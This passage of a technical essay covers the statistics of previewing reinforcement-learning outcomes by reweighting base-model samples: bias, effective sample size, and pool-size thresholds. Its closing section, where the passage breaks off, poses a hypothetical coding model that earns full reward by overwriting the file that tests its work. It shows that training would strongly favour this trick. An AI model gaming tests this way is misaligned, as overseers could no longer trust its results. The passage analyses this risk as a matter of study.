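BR-SNIS, a method from Cardoso and colleagues, can remove much of the bias by carrying one output from pool to pool. Each round adds n − 1 fresh outputs to the carried one, computes the weighted estimate, and picks one member of the pool, with probability proportional to its weight, to carry into the next round. The distribution of the carried output gradually approaches the tilted distribution. A pool with one member from the tilted distribution and the rest from the base model gives an unbiased estimate. In the two-outcome example, replacing one of ten base-model outputs with one from the tilted distribution raises the average estimate from 49% to exactly 69%.

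The final estimate averages the rounds after an initial warm-up. Its guarantee requires bounded weights. Each round multiplies the bound on the bias by (2ω − 1)/(2ω + n − 2), where ω is the largest possible weight divided by the average weight. With n = 10, this factor is 0.59 for the example's ω of 6.9. For ω = 1,000 it is 0.996, and cutting the bound tenfold takes more than 500 rounds. The method therefore works best in cases that a moderately larger pool would also have fixed.

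### The KL divergence measured from the weights

A pool also tends to understate how far the tilted distribution lies from the base model. Phan and colleagues study the estimate

D = log n − H, where H = −Σ vᵢ log vᵢ

H is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when all n weights are equal. D equals the pool's value of t × (expected reward) − log Z, so it gives the 0.30 and 1.69 nats computed earlier for the pool of ten. D is zero when the weights are equal and reaches its maximum, log n, when one output has all the weight.

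This cap varies widely across the pool sizes used in published work. The regression method of Brantley and colleagues uses eight responses per prompt, which puts the cap at 2.1 nats. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 600 responses per prompt to build preference data for training reward models. A pool of that size would raise the cap to 6.4 nats.

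A finite pool can also overstate the shift, but the error in that direction is small on average. Phan and colleagues prove that for every pool size, the mean of D exceeds the true divergence KL(pₜ ‖ p) by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. Their result requires the divergence to be finite, but the rewards need no upper limit and M can be infinite.

Their proof compares picking a member from a pool in proportion to weight with picking one uniformly at random. The KL divergence between these procedures, counting both the picked member and the rest of the pool, equals the mean of D and is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the members left behind, which have lower weights than usual when the pick is by weight. This part is at most log(2n/(n + 1)), which is below log 2. The second comes from the change in the picked member, given the others, and is at most the true divergence.

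The constant is probably larger than necessary. Phan and colleagues searched several families of distributions, including a million random pairs on 256 outcomes, and the largest excess they found was about 0.14 nats. It occurred when the target resembled a component that made up only 1% of the sampling distribution.

The second theorem shows that the KL divergence of the soft best-of-n policy from the base model is no larger than the mean of D, because discarding information, here the rest of the pool, cannot increase a KL divergence. The policy's divergence is also no larger than that of the tilted distribution, which follows from the result about c. Soft best-of-n pulls every factor towards c while the factors' average under the base model stays at 1, and this kind of contraction lowers the divergence.

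Aminian and colleagues had earlier bounded the same divergence using only the range of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and R, their bound is

log( n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−tR)) )

The table compares these quantities in the two-outcome example, in nats.

| n | KL of soft best-of-n from the base model | Mean of D | Reward-range bound | log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
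| 10 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 2.82 | 4.61 |
| Limit of large n | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | none |

The reward-range bound is loose because it does not depend on how common the high-reward outputs are. If the rewarded behaviour had a base rate of 90% instead of 10%, the same tilt would move the distribution by only 0.08 nats, but the bound would stay the same.

Phan and colleagues tested this dependence with eight possible outputs, few enough to calculate soft best-of-n exactly. They kept the base distribution fixed and tried four sets of rewards between 0 and 1, ranging from an aligned case, where the most likely outputs had the highest rewards, to an anti-aligned case, where the least likely outputs did. The true divergence was small in the aligned case and much larger in the anti-aligned one. The mean of D over 50,000 pools stayed close to the exact soft best-of-n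 divergence for all four sets, while the reward-range bound did not change.

A single pool can give a value of D far from the mean. In the other simulations, averaging 16 pools was enough for a reliable upper bound on the soft best-of-n divergence, and the average of 64 pools was very close to the mean.

The guarantee is one-sided, since the mean of D can be far below the true divergence. In the three-output example at t = 3, the true divergence is 2.49 nats, but D cannot be that high for a pool of ten candidates. A high mean is therefore better evidence that the shift is large than a low mean is that the shift is small.

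This bias also affects a tilt chosen by matching a KL target. Suppose a training run ended 1.00 nat from the base model on prompts like the two-outcome example, so the correct tilt is 3.0. With pools of ten, the average D reaches 1.00 only at a tilt of about 4.3. This stronger tilt raises the average estimate of the behaviour's rate from 49% to about 60%, still 9 points below the true rate.

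## How the effective sample size falls as the tilt grows

A preview becomes noisier and more biased as a few outputs take over most of the weight. The usual measure of this concentration is the effective sample size (ESS):

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1 / Σ vᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n when every output has the same weight, and 1 when a single output has all the weight. Kish introduced the measure in 1965 to express the precision lost to unequal weights, according to *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to reweighting samples in gravitational-wave astronomy. For the pool of ten, the ESS is 5.6 at t = 1, 2.2 at t = 2 and 1.3 at t = 3. At t = 3, one output carries 86% of the weight.

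### Why the formula counts samples

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, repeat a short justification from Owen for the ESS. If the weights vᵢ are fixed, and the feature values fᵢ have variance σ² and are independent of each other and of the weights, then the weighted average Σ vᵢ fᵢ has variance σ² Σ vᵢ², or σ²/ESS. This is also the variance of a plain average of ESS draws.

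In a preview the weights are random, and the behaviour of interest often depends on the reward. The formal definition of effective sample size covers this case. It is n times the variance of an average over n outputs drawn directly from the tilted distribution, divided by the variance of the weighted estimate. Computing this ratio requires knowing the tilted distribution, so practitioners approximate it with the formula above. Kong sketched the derivation in a 1992 technical report, and Elvira and colleagues filled in the missing steps. The derivation ignores the bias, makes two Taylor approximations and drops a remainder term, and the resulting formula does not include the behaviour.

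The approximation is therefore better for some behaviours than for others. In the earlier two-outcome example, 10% of base outputs show a rewarded behaviour, and the tilt gives each of them 20 times the weight of the rest. For a large pool, the formula gives an ESS of 21% of n. That is correct for a behaviour unrelated to the reward. For the rewarded behaviour, the true variance ratio gives an ESS of 42% of n, about twice the formula's figure.

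### The second-moment ratio

Because squaring a weight doubles its tilt, the average squared weight at tilt t is the normaliser at tilt 2t. Write Z(t) for the normaliser at tilt t. As the pool grows, the ESS approaches n/M, where M is the second-moment ratio:

M = Z(2t) / Z(t)²

An average square equals the variance plus the square of the average. Dividing both by the squared average weight gives

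M = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / average weight)²

The ratio in brackets is the coefficient of variation. In the pool of ten at t = 1, the average weight is 2.15 and the standard deviation is 1.91. The coefficient of variation is 0.885, so M is 1.78 and the ESS is 10/1.78 = 5.6, as before.

M also measures how far the tilted distribution lies from the base model. Since w/Z equals pₜ/p,

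M − 1 = Σ p(y) [ pₜ(y)/p(y) − 1 ]²

The right-hand side is the chi-squared divergence of the tilted distribution from the base model. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) bases its account of the required sample size on this divergence. M is also the average of pₜ/p over outputs drawn from the tilted distribution. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio over the same outputs, so log M is at least the KL divergence.

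The growth of M depends on how much reward is left to gain. The slope of log Z(t) is the expected reward at tilt t, which makes the slope of log M

2 × [ expected reward at tilt 2t − expected reward at tilt t ]

M rises quickly if doubling the tilt would still add a lot of reward, and levels off once doubling it would add almost none. Whether more reward is available depends on the upper end of the base model's reward distribution.

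### Normal, uniform and pass/fail rewards

Suppose the rewards of base-model outputs to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean does not affect the weights, so set it to zero. Then Z(t) = exp(t²/2), and

M = exp(2t²) / exp(t²) = exp(t²)

M is 2.7 at t = 1, 55 at t = 2, about 8,100 at t = 3 and about 8.9 million at t = 4. With n = 1,000 outputs, n/M is therefore 368, 18, 0.12 and 0.0001. The ESS of an actual pool is always at least 1, so n/M cannot be the ESS at t = 3 or t = 4.

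The ESS computed from a modest pool is usually higher than n/M because M depends on outputs that the pool does not contain. Tilting a normal distribution moves its centre from 0 to t and leaves its width unchanged, but the squared weights are concentrated around a reward of 2t. At t = 3, that is six standard deviations above the base mean, a level the base model exceeds about once in a billion outputs. The computed ESS is therefore unreliable for detecting when the pool is too small.

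When the reward is normally distributed, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the base model is t²/2, so M is the exponential of twice the KL divergence. M is about 7.4 when the divergence is 1 nat and about 22,000 when it is 5 nats.

If the reward is instead uniform between 0 and 1, Z(t) = (eᵗ − 1)/t and

M = (t/2) × (eᵗ + 1)/(eᵗ − 1)

The last factor is within 0.01% of 1 by t = 10, so M is practically t/2. At t = 200, a uniform reward has M = 100, whereas a normal reward with unit variance would have M = e⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. Under a strong tilt, the expected reward is about 1 − 1/t, so doubling the tilt adds only about 1/(2t).

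For a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0, let a be the pass rate of the base model and s the pass rate under the tilt. Then

M = s²/a + (1 − s)²/(1 − a)

As the tilt grows, s approaches 1 and M approaches 1/a. Once passing outputs hold nearly all the weight, a stronger tilt can shift little more weight to them. For a base pass rate of 10%, M never exceeds 10, and a pool of 1,000 keeps an ESS of about 100 however strong the tilt. In the strong-tilt limit, the ESS is the number of passing outputs in the pool, unless there are none, in which case all the weights are equal and the ESS is n.

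A fair comparison between rewards has to account for their units. A uniform reward on [0, 1] has a standard deviation of only 0.29, and a pass/fail reward with a 10% pass rate has a standard deviation of 0.30, so the next table gives M with the tilt measured per standard deviation of reward.

| Tilt per standard deviation | Normal | Uniform | Pass/fail, 10% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
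| 2 | 55 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 8.9 million | 6.9 | 10.0 |

At the weakest tilt, the pass/fail reward has the highest M of the three. Passing outputs are uncommon and score three standard deviations above the average, so even a mild tilt gives them much larger weights than the rest. By a tilt of 2, the order of the three has changed, and the normal reward's M keeps growing faster.

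### Three regimes for a growing tilt

In *Fundamental Limits for Weighted Empirical Approximations of Tilted Distributions*, Iyer, Mandal and colleagues (2025) study how the error of the reweighted sample changes when the pool and the tilt grow together. Their results are intended for finance and climate science, but they apply to any quantity that one can sample and tilt, which here is the reward. They measure error by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, over all reward thresholds, between the estimated and true shares of outputs below the threshold.

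For a fixed tilt and a continuous reward, they prove that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The error multiplied by √n converges to a random quantity whose mean lies between two constant multiples of √M, and the constants are the same for every reward distribution and tilt. The typical error is therefore of order √(M/n), or 1/√ESS.

If the tilt increases with the pool size, the error still goes to zero as long as M/n does too. This theorem requires only a finite normaliser at every tilt, so it covers rewards with a few discrete values. For the roll of a fair die, M approaches 6 and never exceeds it, so the tilt can grow at any speed. Iyer and colleagues use the same example to illustrate the theorem, but they conclude that the tilt must stay below (log n)/6 because their calculation uses the average weight in place of M.

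When M/n does not go to zero, the analysis assumes that the reward has a maximum and that the probability of scoring within x of it shrinks roughly like x^α, for some α > 0. Uniform rewards and normal rewards truncated at a maximum both have α = 1. M then grows polynomially in the tilt t, roughly like t^α. The behaviour of the reweighted sample depends on how many pool members have rewards within 1/t of the maximum, since each of these has at least e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the largest possible weight. Their expected number is proportional to n/M.

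| M/n tends to | Outputs within 1/t of the maximum | Limit of the reweighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| zero | more and more | the tilted distribution; distances below the maximum, multiplied by t, follow a gamma distribution |
| a positive constant | a random handful | a random distribution that depends on where those few outputs happen to fall |
| infinity | almost always none | the same limit as the highest reward in the pool |

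Suppose the reward is uniform between 0 and 1, and t = 100. The true tilted distribution then has an average reward of 0.99. A pool of 10,000 outputs has about 100 in the top hundredth of the reward range, enough to reproduce the shape of the tilted distribution there. A pool of 100 has one on average and none in 37% of cases, so the estimate depends heavily on which outputs are drawn. Raising the pool size n in proportion to t would not help, because the top 1/t of the range would still contain one output on average.

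A pool of ten candidates usually has none in the top 1%. The reweighted sample is then close to best-of-n, and the estimate of the expected reward averages about 0.91, the expected maximum of ten uniform draws.

A pass/fail reward does not satisfy the assumption about thinning out, because many outputs have exactly the maximum reward. The limits in the table therefore don't apply to it, but the more general theorem does. Since M cannot exceed 1/a, M/n goes to zero as the pool grows, however the tilt changes.

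### Rewards without a ceiling

Iyer and colleagues emphasise the contrast between bounded and unbounded quantities. For the unbounded case, they consider densities that fall off like exp(−K|x|ᵏ), with k above 1. M grows roughly like the exponential of a constant times t^(k/(k−1)). A normal distribution has k = 2, which gives the t² found above. A thinner tail with k = 4 gives t^(4/3), and a fatter one with k = 1.5 gives t³. In all these cases, M grows faster than any polynomial in t.

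When k = 1, the reward is exponential and M stops being a usable guide. If the reward's standard deviation is 1, the tilted distribution exists for every t below 1, but M is infinite from t = 0.5 upwards. For t from 0.5 up to 1, the weighted estimate still converges to the right answer, because the law of large numbers requires only a finite average weight, but it does not converge at the usual 1/√n rate.

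Iyer and colleagues also state the three regimes informally for tails like the normal one, but the last regime cannot hold as stated. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves a rule under which a normal reward needs only somewhat more than exp(t²/2) outputs, far fewer than M. With t = 5 and a pool of 100 million, for example, many outputs share the weight, even though an M/n of about 720 would suggest that the best output dominates. Half of the tilted distribution lies above a reward of 5, where the pool contains about 29 outputs, and about 3,000 more lie between 4 and 5.

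A condition in Sanz-Alonso and Wang's paper helps explain why M is the right pool size for some rewards and not for others. They prove that a pool much smaller than M gives a badly wrong answer for at least one behaviour, provided that the variance of pₜ/p under the tilted distribution stays below M². For a uniform reward, this variance approaches M²/3 as the tilt grows, so the result applies. For a normal reward, it is M² × (exp(t²) − 1), which grows far above the limit. A few extremely high-scoring outputs then inflate M but contribute little to the tilted distribution.

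Iyer and colleagues simulate only textbook distributions. With an exponential distribution of rate 5, the reweighted samples match the target when the tilt and pool size increase so that M/n shrinks. They test both shrinking and growing M/n with a uniform distribution and with a Beta(2, 5) distribution, which is bounded and thins out quickly near its maximum. For these two distributions, the match is good when M/n shrinks, but when it grows, the highest sample takes far more weight than the others.

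The Beta(2, 5) case also shows that polynomial growth can still require many samples. It has α = 5, and at t = 50, one of the plotted tilts, M is about 16,000. A normal reward with the same standard deviation would have an M of about e⁶⁴, so the ceiling makes M far smaller, but a pool of a few hundred outputs would be too small in either case.

### What reward-model scores look like

A reward model usually produces a continuous score with no fixed ceiling, so the calculation for normally distributed scores is a natural starting point. *BEACON* (2025), which proposes a method for deciding when to stop sampling, found that scores for a single prompt were commonly close to normal, but that some prompts had mostly high scores and a few very low ones. The low outliers hardly affect M because their weights are close to zero, but they inflate the standard deviation σ, so exp(t²σ²) would overstate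 M for these prompts.

Other measured distributions are further from a single bell curve. Aouad and colleagues examined four prompts with 8,192 scored responses each and concluded that the distributions need not be normal. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) scored 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school maths problems and found two normal clusters with different means and widths. Two other reward models gave the same pattern.

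M depends more on the upper tail of the scores than on their overall shape. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) looked at a small Llama model's answers to competition maths questions. The bulk of the scores was lopsided or had several peaks, but the top 20% followed a normal curve in all nine additional cases it checked. If that holds more widely, M should grow roughly like exp(t²σ²) over the range the samples cover, with σ taken from the fitted tail rather than all the scores.

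When the scores form two clusters, the wider one eventually determines both M and the result of the tilt. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this for best-of-n. The highest of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so as n grows, the top-scoring candidate eventually comes from the cluster with the larger σ, even if that cluster has the lower mean. If wrong answers have the lower mean but the wider spread, the accuracy of best-of-n first rises and then falls as n grows.

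The same reversal happens under a tilt as the effective sample size falls. Suppose half of the base model's answers are correct, and rewards have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones.

| t | Correct answers under the tilt | M | n/M for 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 2.7 | 368 |
| 1.6 | 50% | 165 | 6 |
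| 3 | 7% | 1.1 billion | below 0.000001 |

With 1,000 outputs, accuracy improves as the tilt grows over the range where the curve is well estimated. It falls at tilts where a few wrong answers with very high scores have most of the weight, and the estimate there depends on whether the pool happened to include them.

Every reward model has a maximum score on texts of limited length, because there are only finitely many such texts. This ceiling helps little in practice if outputs near it are very rare. If a normal reward had a ceiling five standard deviations above the mean, M would be 46 at t = 2, about 1,350 at t = 3 and about 17,000 at t = 4. The last figure is far below the 8.9 million without a ceiling, but still larger than most pools. At t = 200, the tilt implied by the training settings of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, M would be about 65 million.

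Sampling also cannot establish where the ceiling is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studied the tails of reward models by scoring 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. It also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards, because sampling is an inefficient way to probe the extreme tail. A sample of 16,000 responses can test the fit of a normal curve only up to about four standard deviations above the mean, but M at t = 3 depends on rewards around six standard deviations above it.

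Rewards avoid this problem when a reasonable share of base outputs gets the top score. If that share is a, pₜ/p cannot exceed 1/a for any output, so M cannot either. This covers pass/fail checks, as well as a judge that gives whole-number grades from 1 to 10 if enough outputs earn a 10. The ESS can still be low when passing is rare. At a base pass rate of 1%, a strong tilt leaves 1,000 outputs with an ESS of about 10.

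A trainer can give a continuous score the same property by clipping it. If 1% of base outputs reach the clipping level, M is at most 100 at any tilt. The preview has to use the same clipped reward as the training run. Clipping the scores only in the preview would also keep the ESS up, but the estimate would describe the optimum of a different reward.

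## How many samples an accurate estimate needs

The second-moment ratio M can overstate how large a pool has to be. Chatterjee and Diaconis came to the problem through Donald Knuth's use of importance sampling to count the paths that cross a 10-by-10 grid without revisiting a point. Knuth's running estimate fluctuated wildly, but exact computation later showed that his answer, about 1.6 × 10²⁴, was surprisingly accurate. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the required sample size is near the exponential of a KL divergence.

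### A threshold at exp(KL)

Let ρ(y) = pₜ(y)/p(y), and let L = KL(pₜ ‖ p), which is the average of log ρ under the tilted distribution. If log ρ is close to L for most outputs drawn from the tilted distribution, a pool of about exp(L) outputs is necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate.

An accurate estimate needs roughly exp(L) samples or more. The average of ρ over base-model outputs is exactly 1, so at most one in K of them can have a ratio of K or more. A typical output of the tilted distribution has a ratio near exp(L), so such outputs make up at most about one in exp(L) of base-model outputs. A pool much smaller than exp(L) will usually contain none of them.

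For sufficiency, suppose n = exp(L + m) for some margin m. Set aside the outputs with a ratio above exp(L + m/2). The estimate from the remaining outputs has a variance of at most exp(L + m/2)/n, which is exp(−m/2). Adding back a term for the outputs set aside gives a bound on the average error for a yes-or-no label when Z is known:

exp(−m/4) + 2 √[ tilted probability that log ρ exceeds L + m/2 ]

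With a pass/fail reward, a 10% base pass rate and a very strong tilt, every passing output has a ratio of 10 and L is log 10. The rule then gives a sample size of about ten, which is the average number of outputs needed to see one pass.

With a normal reward of unit variance, log ρ has mean t²/2 and standard deviation t under the tilted distribution. The threshold pool size, exp(t²/2), is 1.6, 7.4, 90 and about 3,000 at t = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The transition around this threshold is gradual. At t = 4, pool sizes within one standard deviation of log n = 8 range from 55 to about 163,000 outputs.

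The theorem locates the threshold on a logarithmic scale but is little use for setting error bars. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to optimise the constants. At t = 3, the bound above guarantees an average error below 10 points only with about three billion outputs, whereas the ordinary variance bound guarantees it with 810,000.

### Below the threshold

A second theorem covers the self-normalised estimate that a preview uses. Above the threshold, its conclusion is similar to the first theorem's but with a weaker bound, and its converse, for sample sizes below the threshold, is more worrying.

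If log ρ is concentrated, the tilted distribution seldom produces outputs with a ratio of at most exp(L − m/2). By the one-in-K argument, the chance that a pool of n = exp(L − m) outputs contains any with a higher ratio is at most exp(−m/2). If it contains none, the estimate gives the low-ratio outputs a total share of 100%, because normalised weights sum to one.

For example, a normal reward at t = 6 has L = 18, which requires about 66 million outputs. Only 2.3% of the tilted distribution has a reward below 4, but 97% of pools of 1,000 outputs contain no reward above 4, so each of those pools would put that share at 100%. If Z were known, the problem would be visible, because the unnormalised probability estimates would usually add up to a few hundredths at most, rather than 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides the problem because it makes the estimates always add up to 1.

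### Behaviours that are rare under the tilt

An error of one percentage point is too large when the true share is 0.1%. For small relative error, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate result. Restrict the tilted distribution to the outputs that show the behaviour, and let L′ be the KL divergence of this restricted distribution from the base model. The estimate needs about exp(L′) outputs, where

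L′ = (average of log ρ among those outputs) + log(1/s)

and s is the behaviour's share under the tilt. If the behaviour is unrelated to the reward, the average is just L, and a share of 0.1% multiplies the required pool by 1,000. At t = 3 with a normal reward, that turns 90 outputs into 90,000.

Estimating the share of a behaviour that the reward suppresses can take far fewer outputs. If the share falls from 10% to 0.1% and all of the behaviour's outputs have the same weight, L′ is only log 10. However, this theorem also assumes a known Z. A preview has to estimate Z from the same pool, so it still needs roughly exp(L) outputs.

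### When to use exp(KL) and when to use M

An estimate from only about exp(L) samples is still badly biased, because its average over pools of n samples can give an output at most n times its base probability. For example, with a standard normal reward and t = 3, outputs with rewards above 3 make up 0.135% of the base distribution but half of the tilted one. Here exp(L) is about 90, and pools of that size give these outputs an average share of at most 12%.

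The same limit gives an exact minimum pool size for any tolerance. The variance bound also gives a sufficient size, because it keeps the mean squared error at or below M/n. For a tolerance of 5 points, the table compares the exact minimum with the size at which the variance bound guarantees a typical error of at most 5 points.

| Tilt, normal reward | exp(KL) | Smaller pools understate some share by over 5 points on average | The variance bound guarantees 5 points |
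|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 5 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 97 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 90 | 5,700 | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 3,000 | 940,000 | 3.6 billion |

A careful user needs a pool size somewhere between the values in the last two columns. exp(KL) is best read as the pool size below which a preview is hopeless. M is the right quantity for judging the size of the squared error, and so for deciding whether to trust a standard error.

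The choice between exp(KL) and M matters much less for some rewards. For a uniform reward on [0, 1] at a strong tilt, exp(KL) is about 0.37t and M is 0.5t. For a pass/fail reward, both approach one over the base pass rate. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, applied both criteria to rare events in physical simulations and got the same growth rates, with different constants. The KL analysis also needed fewer assumptions.

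*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from several divergences. The divergence of n normalised weights from n equal weights is at most log n for the KL divergence, n − 1 for the chi-squared divergence and 1 − 1/n for the total variation distance (the largest difference in any behaviour's probability). If the target's divergence from the base model is clearly larger than this maximum, then with probability at least one half the estimate fails on some quantity. The argument assumes that Z is known.

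For a normal reward at t = 3 and tolerances of 0.1, the KL condition requires 50 outputs and the chi-squared condition about 6,700. The total variation condition requires only four, and at these tolerances it can never require more than seven, since the distance cannot exceed 1. The chi-squared condition is so much stricter because it concerns the average of ρ under the tilted distribution, which equals M and is harder to estimate. Sanz-Alonso's table gives about 1,000 instead of 6,700 because it relies on a simulation, and even 100 million draws missed most of the extreme values that determine M.

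### Coverage and errors in the reward

Language model researchers call the same requirement coverage, and usually discuss it when studying whether selecting by an imperfect reward produces better answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the average, over a good policy's outputs, of the policy's probability divided by the base model's. This average equals M when the good policy is the tilted distribution.

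Even when the reward model has a small mean squared error, ε², on base-model outputs, any selection method will in some cases fall short of the good policy by at least a quarter of √(coverage × ε²) in true reward. The square root appears because moving to the tilted distribution can multiply a root-mean-square error by up to √M. At t = 2 with a normal reward, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on base outputs could become an average error of 0.74. In best-of-n, a larger n also finds more of the reward model's mistakes along with better outputs.

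Huang and colleagues also warn that drawing exact samples from the tilted distribution by rejection can take about exp(R/β) attempts when rewards range from 0 to R. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 attempts. This is a worst case, and for a pass/fail reward the number depends on the base pass rate instead. Huang and colleagues prefer a chi-squared penalty, for which the ideal weights grow linearly with reward and the number of attempts is on the order of R/β, or about ten in this example.

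Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to the squared-error assumption because people usually train reward models on comparisons, and a true numerical reward may not exist. They assume instead that the learned and true rewards seldom disagree about which of two base-model outputs is better. They measure coverage by the probability, under the good policy, that the ratio exceeds a chosen level. In this setting, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate up to a logarithmic factor, whereas Huang and colleagues had found it suboptimal for expected reward.

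Agreement on comparisons is enough for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the rewards, but it does not determine a tilted distribution, which also depends on the gaps between them. A preview that only predicts the effect of training on a given reward needs neither assumption, because the training run uses the same flawed reward. The assumptions matter if the preview is used to conclude that the trained model's answers will be better.

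*Primitives and Paths* (2026) uses "coverage" more loosely, to mean the probability that a base model gives to high-quality responses. Pass@k at large k is a natural but imperfect way to measure this probability.

### A budget in nats

Inverting the rule gives a limit of log n nats for a pool of n samples. The last column below applies the 5-point minimum from the earlier table to show the most of that limit that can be used when rewards are normally distributed.

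| Outputs per prompt | Budget, log n | Usable at best, normal reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.8 nats | 1.0 nats |
| 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 3.4 nats |
| 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 1 million | 13.8 nats | 8.0 nats |
| 10¹³ | 29.9 nats | 20 nats |

Each extra nat requires a pool 2.7 times as large, so the budget grows slowly with computing power. Some of the largest pools in published work are still near the 10,000 row. Aouad and colleagues applied exponential tilting to 8,192 responses per prompt, a budget of 9.0 nats, and Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000, or 9.9 nats. Aouad and colleagues treated each pool as the whole base distribution, so their tilted reward and KL divergence are exact for the pool but not for the model.

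### How far trained policies move

Divergence in trained models is mostly measured per token or per byte, so totals for whole responses have to be calculated from those rates. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 66 fine-tuned models with their base models and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits (0.28 nats) per byte. At that rate, a 500-byte answer would be about 140 nats from the base model, too far for any feasible pool of samples to give an accurate estimate. But those are fine-tuned models of all kinds, and reinforcement learning probably moves a model less.

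In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning had changed the model less. They measured KL(p ‖ q), the reverse of the direction in the theorem, so their values cannot be used directly in the budget. They explain this result by arguing that training on a model's own outputs favours the nearest policy that solves the task. If training found exactly that policy, its divergence from the base model would be log(1/a), where a is the base model's pass rate. This is 2.3 nats at a pass rate of 10% and 6.9 nats at 0.1%.

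Some of the gain from training can come from a very small shift. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the divergence between base and trained models peaks within the first two tokens of a response. Training raised the probability of a favoured opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Counting only whether a response starts that way, the divergence is 0.7 nats for Olmo and 1.2 nats for Qwen. Supplying a two-token opening to the untrained Olmo model raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 42% to 78%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. A pool of 50 outputs from the untrained Olmo model would contain about seven with the favoured opening, enough for a rough preview of its effect.

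The rest of the response can still use up the divergence that the sample size allows. With the opening supplied, Olmo's responses averaged about 6,700 tokens, so a divergence of 0.001 nats per token would add 6.7 nats. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) examined a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model after two kinds of reinforcement learning. One left more than 98% of token positions almost unchanged, and the other more than 83%. Even with the first method, the remaining 2% of a 5,000-token response would be about 100 positions. If those diverged by an average of 0.3 nats, they would add about 30 nats.

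The number of samples best-of-n needs to match a trained policy depends on how much likelier the policy makes its outputs than the base model did. An informal argument that best-of-n cannot stand in for training, which also uses the figure of 30 nats, relies instead on how improbable the outputs are under the base model. It holds that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences 30 or more nats from the base model, and that nobody will ever draw the e³⁰, or about 10¹³, samples needed to match that. The arithmetic is right, but ordinary text is improbable too. At one nat per token, a typical 100-token response has a base probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ without any training. An increase of 30 nats in log-probability from training looks plausible for long responses, but the improbability of the text does not establish it.

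### Long outputs and multi-step tasks

The KL divergence over a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so small changes at each token add up, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the total.

Suppose an agent makes independent choices, each careful with probability 50%, and earns one point for every careful choice. A tilt of t = 0.85 raises the probability to 70%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.082 nats per choice. By the binomial formula of Chatterjee and Diaconis, an accurate estimate needs about two outputs for ten choices, 3,700 for 100 choices, and 5 × 10³⁵ for 1,000 choices. For 100 choices, M is 2.8 million. The threshold becomes sharper as the number of choices increases, because the spread of log ρ grows only with the square root of that number.

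*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* reaches a similar conclusion for best-of-n when rewards accrue token by token and each token depends on the one before. If the pool size n grows exponentially with output length, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by that length, approaches a constant. This constant is zero only if log n grows at the same rate per token as the tilted distribution's divergence from the base model. With a fixed pool, best-of-n diverges further from the tilted distribution as outputs get longer.

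The problem remains when the only reward is a pass/fail score at the end of a task. If success takes 20 correct decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and a policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence of at least 13.9 nats from the base model. A pool of 1,000 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of containing a success.

Steps where the two distributions agree don't increase the number of samples needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of paths across a square grid that move only up or right. The sampler chooses a direction at random until it hits the far edge, and the target gives every path the same probability. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, each path has 2,000 steps, but exp(KL) is only about 14, because the two distributions differ mainly in when the path reaches the edge. Similarly, estimating the tilted distribution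 over long responses takes few samples if the reward changes only a few decisions in each response, but many if it slightly changes the probabilities at every step.

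## Behaviours missing from the pool that training may still find

Suppose a coding model can earn full reward by overwriting the file that tests its work, and the base model does this once in 100,000 outputs. The trick scores 1 and everything else scores 0. With β = 0.05 the tilt is t = 20, and the trick's share of the tilted distribution is

10⁻⁵ e²⁰ / (10⁻⁵ e²⁰ + 1 − 10⁻⁵) = 99.98%

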